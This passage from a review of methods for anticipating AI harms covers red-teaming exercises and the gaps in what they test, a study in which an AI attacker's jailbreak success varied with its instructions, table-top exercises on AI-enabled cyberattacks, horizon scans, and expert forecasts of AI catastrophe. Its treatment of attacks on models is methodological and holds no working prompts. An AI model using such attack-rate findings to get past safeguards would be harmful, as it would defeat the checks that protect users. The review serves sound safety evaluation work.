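| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 1% | 21% | 1% |
| Personal and financial data | 1% | 0.2% | 3% | 13% |

The STAR testers concentrated on the subjects in their instructions. The other testers had more freedom but clustered around themes of their own, so their coverage was no more even. None of the three exercises closely matched the complaints. Some of that mismatch is harmless, because a person who gets a model's help with a crime has no reason to report it. The STAR testers also couldn't upload documents, as some ordinary users can. But everyday advice made up nearly a third of the complaints and about 1% or less of each exercise, which suggests that people trying to attack a model overlook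 many of the faults that trouble ordinary users.

Testers' backgrounds matter too, though perhaps more for recognising harm than for provoking it. Weidinger and colleagues had other participants judge the conversations. Raters from the targeted group thought the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper reports the other raters' combined rate as both 39% and 30%. Testers from the targeted group were no better than others at getting the model to produce such content.

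*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes work with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many employers and acquaintances regard as inferior. The participants turned their experience of discrimination into strategies for exposing bias. The study had no outsiders for comparison, so it does not show whether people need that experience to do this well. Participants gained a sense of agency, but the work also caused stress and negative thoughts about their own group. Organisers who recruit people for their experience of a harm therefore have to plan for the distress the work may cause them.

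Professional training can limit what a red-teaming exercise tests. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of test prompts, all with a background in computer science. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, and two saw it as detecting unacceptable content. Nineteen concentrated on single exchanges, which would miss a romance scam that builds up over weeks.

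The newest evidence isolates the effect of instructions by using an AI model as the tester. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adapted five real sets of instructions to three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same AI attacker made 100 attempts with each version against each of five models, or 22,500 in all. Attempts succeeded 22% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15%) than when they didn't (19%). These comparisons are weaker than they look because they rest on only five original texts, which also differed in other ways.

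The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the success rate almost as much as the choice of model to attack. A typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of model by about 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21% respectively, so neither effect is very large. People may also respond to wording differently from an AI attacker. Still, Feffer, Qian and colleagues reasonably conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision". If a company reports that testers found little evidence of psychological harm, readers need to know whether anyone asked them to look for it.

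### Harms that need a crowd, or a year

Some harms can't appear in a test, whatever instructions the testers get. Testers could discover that the hospital's dosing software sometimes makes mistakes, but not that nurses will stop checking it, because that happens only after a year of correct answers. Similarly, a tester can get a chatbot to write one misleading news story but can't observe what happens to public trust when millions of people read such stories every day.

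Longer testing doesn't solve this if it ends before release. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 review by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, includes two models that developers tested for six or seven months before the public could use them. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that the same model could help someone write fiction or summarise patients' records, and that a mistake would have very different consequences in each case. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends combining red teaming with field testing, which can show whether weaknesses matter in regular use and whether repeated use creates new ones. For the nurses, a hospital could record how often they check the software's answers in the first month and again in the twelfth.

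### Is red teaming "security theater"?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers, and found no agreement about what red teaming includes, who should do it or what they should report. Some developers gave experts months, while others gave crowdworkers or visitors to an event roughly 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and these participants tended to pursue whatever harm was easiest to provoke. Developers published examples of harmful output in only three of the six cases. All six exercises revealed problems, but none led a developer to withhold its model. The researchers concluded that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

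Red teaming practice remains uneven. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming in China, draws on interviews with 17 people, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who have tested more than 100 products at Microsoft, reply that red teaming is not meant as a standard measurement. A red team can explore a new ability, such as persuasion, and help define the harm, while a benchmark can only measure harms that are already defined. Their team also starts from possible consequences and works back to the ways someone might cause them, so a workshop's threat list could be a useful starting point.

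Even the critics found that, in every case, red teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The exercises may still have been useful even though all six models were released, since a developer can fix a fault before release. But developers often gave so few details that outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked. Red teaming has a good record of finding faults, but it is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, especially when the developer doesn't publish the testers' instructions, their backgrounds and how much time they had.

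### Crises written in advance

Table-top exercises test people and institutions instead of models. The research institute RAND Europe ran three, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing Cabinet members. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the first part, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor let anyone download an equally capable model with few safeguards, so the government could no longer contain the problem by pressuring FlowGPT's developer.

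The officials debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds beforehand. They couldn't reliably assess FlowGPT themselves and depended on what its developer told them. They also couldn't decide what to protect first, because they had no earlier review of which systems were exposed. A workshop might have predicted that governments would be slow, but the exercises showed which decisions delayed them and what information they needed.

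The exercises tested how officials responded to an AI cyberattack. They did not show that such attacks are likely, because the organisers had written the threat before the officials arrived. The organisers had also drawn on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and Stephen Clare is an author of both that report and the account of the exercises. Agreement between the two documents about the danger of AI cyberattacks is therefore not independent support.

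Some of the officials' difficulties also came from the script. They had to weigh the downsides of acting against a national champion because the organisers had made the state its backer. The debate over what counts as a crisis is probably more informative, since it reflects how the officials reacted to events.

Repeating an exercise helps to separate the script's influence from that of the participants. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another scripted crisis, "Robot Insurgency", which RAND researchers in the United States ran four times with participants acting as the president's senior national security advisers. If every group struggles with the same decision, one forceful participant is unlikely to be the reason. Organisers would have to change the script to learn how much it matters, for example by making FlowGPT a foreign product in half the sessions.

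### Taking a fraud claim apart

Suppose a workshop concludes that gangs will soon use AI callers posing as grandchildren to take large sums from older people across the country. No single exercise can test that claim, but each step in the scenario suggests a way to test it.

| Link | Suitable test | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A model within the gangs' reach will conduct the conversation | Red teaming of several models, including downloadable ones | Skilled testers fail with all of them |
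| The caller sounds like a relative | Blind listening test with volunteers | Most listeners detect the fake |
| People agree to pay | Simulated calls to people who have consented to take part | Hardly anyone agrees |
| Gangs prefer this to their existing frauds | Red cell of fraud investigators, checked against police records | AI calls bring in less money for the same effort |
| Banks let the payments through | Authorised test with dummy accounts | Banks stop nearly all of them |
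| Banks and police react too slowly to contain a wave of calls | Table-top exercise | Officials quickly agree on who should act and how |
| National losses become large | Complaint and payment records after such calls begin | Losses stay small although the calls are common |

Microsoft's prototype is relevant to the first link and perhaps part of the second. The other tests need different people, including psychologists, investigators and bank staff.

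The results also show where a defence would do most good. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI completes 90% of calls, 5% of the people who hear a complete call agree to pay, and banks let 40% of those payments through. Then 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 1.8% of calls succeed, and a gang that makes 10,000 calls gets 180 payments. If banks let only 4% through, the gang gets 18. Figures from a real exercise would be rough, because volunteers may be more suspicious than people who answer the phone at home. Gangs would also adapt, perhaps by asking for cash or gift cards, so blocking one route to the harm would not necessarily block the others.

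The organisers don't have to run all seven tests at once. If most volunteers recognise the fake voice and hardly any agree to pay, the speed of the police response matters much less. The listening test and the simulated calls should therefore come before an exercise that needs twenty senior officials in one room.

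## What do horizon scanning and forecasting panels add?

Horizon scanning is a search for threats that few people know about yet. It complements red teaming, because a red team can only test a threat that somebody has thought of. Even a successful test doesn't show how often the harm will happen, so forecasting panels add probabilities for events, in a form researchers can check later.

### How a horizon scan works

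Conservation scientists run the best-documented series of horizon scans. Sutherland and Ockendon recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) that the idea came partly from the experience with biofuels, which American and European governments began promoting in the mid-2000s before conservationists had discussed the environmental harm. The first annual scan followed in 2009.

A horizon scan starts by collecting ideas from many people. For *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, each of the 20 core participants suggested at least two issues, and at least 369 people contributed ideas. The 20 then privately scored the 81 issues from 1 to 1,000, with high scores for issues that were little known and likely to have large environmental effects. The organisers converted the scores to ranks so that generous and harsh scorers had equal influence.

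The highest-ranked issues go to a workshop. Beforehand, two or three participants investigate each issue. They usually don't specialise in it, so they have fewer preconceptions. The group discusses the issues without knowing who proposed them, and then everyone scores them again in private. In the most recent scan, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, 26 people began with 96 issues, discussed 35 and published 15.

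This gives a small panel the benefit of hundreds of other people's reading, and Sutherland and Ockendon put the annual budget at only £9,000. But the scoring penalises familiar threats, so the final list does not rank threats by severity. Habitat loss would score poorly in a conservation scan, as would phishing in a scan of AI crime. A ministry would therefore also need an ordinary threat list.

### Ten years after the first scan

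The organisers later checked their list against events, which is rarely done. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed all 15 topics from the 2009 scan. It summarised what had happened to each, counted how often scientific papers and news articles had mentioned it before and after the scan, and used a Delphi-style procedure to score how much its importance had changed.

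| Development since 2009 | Topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread attention and effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

Eleven of the 15 topics (73%) had developed at least moderately. The five most successful included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and mobile sensors for monitoring the environment. These were not obvious choices. In a 2010 survey of conservation organisations, 77% had not heard of microplastic pollution.

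It is harder to say whether 73% is a good result. The 2009 panel gave no probabilities, so there is no expected success rate to compare it with. Several reviewers had also worked on the scans, and press mentions measure attention as well as harm. It would help to have independent raters assess the issues that the panel considered and rejected. If 70% of those had also grown, the panel's selection would have added almost nothing. The review also started from the published list, so it measured how many warnings came true but not how many important developments the panel missed.

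Sutherland and colleagues found little evidence that participants' expertise had influenced the topics identified in ten years of scans, which complicates the advice to choose participants carefully. This may be because the scans collect ideas widely, so participants don't have to rely on what they already know. Even so, Sutherland and Ockendon say they have struggled to recruit people with a good grasp of new technologies.

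A later review of the issues from the 2016 scan found that AI had become part of routine conservation work faster than the scanners expected, according to Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025). It also found that an international agreement had partly averted another of their concerns, unregulated fishing in the central Arctic.

### A scan of military AI

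Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025) used a similar procedure in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* to look for ethical problems with AI that enhances soldiers' performance. Thirty-three participants from eight countries proposed 62 issues and privately gave each a different score from 0 to 1,000. For each shortlisted issue, at least two people other than its proposer acted as "cynics" and researched it in depth. Twenty participants then met in Boston for two days, and the group published 12 issues. These included hackable brain implants, pressure on soldiers to accept enhancements, and the question of who is responsible for a decision when several people's brains are linked.

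The published account leaves the meeting's effect unclear because it gives the size of the shortlist as 20 in one place and 12 in another. If the shortlist had 20 issues, the discussion removed or merged eight of them. If it had 12, the private scores had already determined most of the result.

The scan was also slow to appear, and a scan loses much of its value if readers learn of an issue after it has arrived. The workshop took place in June 2022, and the paper was published in December 2025. The group expected the earliest issues, such as training people to work with AI advice, to matter within five years, and three and a half of those years had passed by publication.

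Twenty-six of the 33 participants came from the humanities and social sciences. That suits a search for ethical problems, but it leaves few people with the expertise to judge when a brain implant will work. Hereth and colleagues acknowledge that their timings may be wrong, but they defend the method partly by citing a review that found 14 of 18 predictions in an old Delphi study on health care were accurate. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites the same review, so both defences rely on one result from another field.

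Other organisers have recruited more widely. For *Meeting sustainable development goals via robotics and autonomous systems*, researchers contacted 1,078 people directly and others through mailing lists and social media, and 102 people answered the first questionnaire. The researchers asked about opportunities as well as threats.

### The IDEA protocol

Hereth and colleagues describe their method as a version of the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Most researchers use IDEA to estimate quantities and probabilities. Experts first *investigate* a question alone and give a private estimate. They then see one another's anonymous answers and *discuss* the evidence and what the question means. Each expert makes a second private *estimate*, and the organisers *aggregate* the second estimates mathematically, usually by averaging. Unlike in a traditional Delphi panel, the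 experts talk to each other, but they don't have to agree on a final figure.

In IDEA, experts often give four numbers instead of one. Suppose the health ministry wants to know how many hospitals will report an AI-assisted drug theft by 2030. A specialist gives the lowest plausible number (2), then the highest (20), then a best guess (6), and then the chance that the true number is between 2 and 20 (70%). This order makes people consider the extremes before they settle on a best guess. The organisers then widen or narrow each range to the same level of confidence, such as 80%, so that they can compare the ranges.

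The most detailed test concerned the Great Barrier Reef. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them to estimate ranges for 14 figures that monitoring agencies would soon measure, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. Perfectly calibrated ranges would have contained the true figure 80% of the time. The groups' ranges contained it 69% of the time in the first round and 77% after discussion.

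Averaging people's estimates reduced error more than discussion did. On the researchers' measure of error, the typical individual scored 0.042 in the first round and the typical group average scored 0.032. After discussion, the groups' error fell to 0.027, so about two-thirds of the total improvement came from averaging. Of the 44 people who changed a best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. Some of the largest gains came from people who had misunderstood the question. But every group held a discussion, so the experiment can't show how much people would have improved by reconsidering their answers without one.

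Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. The pooled estimates of all 58 people who completed both rounds were no more accurate than those of an average group of five to nine. Organisers may therefore need fewer people to estimate a measurable quantity well than to list every threat.

IDEA has also done well on other subjects. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, Wintle and colleagues, 2016) found that it compared well with a simple average and a prediction market when people forecast geopolitical events. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) asked five groups whether 25 social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Participants' judgements were on the correct side of 50% in 84% of cases. That measure treats 51%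 and 99% as equally good answers, so it reveals little about calibration.

### From hacking tests to probabilities

Since 2025, researchers have used IDEA to quantify parts of AI risk scenarios. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts estimated the probability that a criminal group would succeed at one step of an attack, developing and deploying malware, with help from an imaginary AI model. The researchers showed them the hardest task the model could solve in a standard set of hacking problems, then repeated the question with harder tasks. This produced a curve relating test results to probabilities of success.

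*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to whole chains of events. Experts see the full risk model before they estimate any step, then focus their discussion on the steps where their first estimates differ most. The modified Delphi panel in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also followed this protocol.

IDEA's record on reefs and elections doesn't show that these figures are right. The reef forecasts could be checked because monitoring agencies soon published the reef's temperature. But nobody keeps a register of criminal groups that tried and failed to build malware with an AI model, so a success rate of, say, 30% is very difficult to check.

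Suitable experts are also scarce. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) pointed out that few people understand both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur, and that consulting them is expensive. Some wanted to find out whether language models could replace these experts, while others worried that little evidence supports this. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate panels of simulated experts. It also cites earlier work in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias.

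### Turning a scenario into a question

Forecasting panels avoid some of these problems by asking only about events that people will be able to observe. "Criminals will use cloned voices to steal drugs from hospitals" is too vague to score. A panel might instead forecast the answer to "Before 1 January 2030, will a British police force or court publicly confirm that someone used a synthetic voice to obtain controlled drugs from a hospital?" This question has a deadline, a source that settles the answer, and a definition of what counts. It is also slightly narrower than the original claim, since a theft that the police never solve would count as "no".

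These rules can determine whether an event counts. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies and runs forecasting exercises, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released, though many people would call it a restriction.

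Once the answers are known, researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened. An event counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that doesn't. The score is

[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²] / 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065.

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Some tournaments use a version that doubles these numbers.) Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by exaggerating to 100%. But luck affects scores a great deal when there are few questions. Wintle and colleagues chose 25 questions per person partly because their earlier analyses had found Brier scores unstable with fewer than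 20.

### What forecasters expected in mid-2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the survey that included the question on government restrictions. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and its respondents were AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

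The institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

For several other questions, the respondents had to assume a particular pace of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A "catastrophe" here means that more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years.

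| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| In 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The institute summarises the effect of rapid progress as a fivefold increase in the risk of catastrophe. This fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. The cybercrime forecasts will be the first in the table that anyone can check, once the FBI publishes its 2026 figures.

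The definition of the harm affects these numbers at least as much as the choice of experts. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that the smaller event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough probability of 0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%, compared with 1% or less for a catastrophe by 2030. The much higher figures from Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel use another definition of catastrophe. They are also averages, which rise more than medians when a few people give very high answers.

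A median also does not show how far experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed earlier surveys in the same series and found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and the other half from differences between people. A government that consulted two or three of these experts could therefore get a very different forecast from one that consulted the whole panel.

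### The 2022 tournament and its first results

In an earlier study, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters and rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. They still disagreed at the end. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%.

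Recruitment may explain part of the gap. Among the experts, 42% had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI catastrophe, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate test on members of the public, the median estimate of an existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question included the odds of rare events, such as being struck by lightning.

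By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

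These four results are weak evidence that the experts' fears about AI deserve more trust. They cover the same few years of progress, so they are close to a single observation, and they concern what AI can do, not whether it will kill people. The experts also expected more change than the superforecasters did in climate technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50.

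Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical forecaster didn't beat simple formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend line. Anyone who pays for a forecasting panel should therefore compare its forecasts with a trend line, which costs almost nothing.

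### Rare events and distant dates

Scores are of very little use for judging forecasts of catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If it doesn't happen, as both expect, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.000001. Both are nearly perfect, even though the tenfold difference between the estimates could matter enormously to a government.

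In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of risk by 2100. Researchers therefore couldn't use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term estimates to believe.

The best evidence on distant forecasts comes from world politics. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy fell as the forecast period lengthened, and it fell faster for border changes than for nuclear weapons.

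This shows that some forecasts over decades can contain useful knowledge. But the samples were small. Tetlock and colleagues also tested how much the result depended on chance events, and the specialists' advantage disappeared when the forecasts were scored as though a nuclear war had happened. They had also deliberately chosen questions about things that change slowly. AI has changed much faster than national borders, so forecasts about it may lose their value sooner.

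A forecasting panel also answers only the questions that its organisers write, and some dangers are hard to put into a question. In a follow-up to the tournament, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The organisers wanted "existential catastrophe" to include a permanent dystopia, but they couldn't find a satisfactory way to test whether one had occurred, so they limited the term to extinction and irreversible collapse. It is similarly hard to write a question about nurses who stop checking the dosing software, because it needs a published figure for how often nurses check, and most hospitals don't record one. The ministry would have to pay for an audit before it could ask for a forecast.
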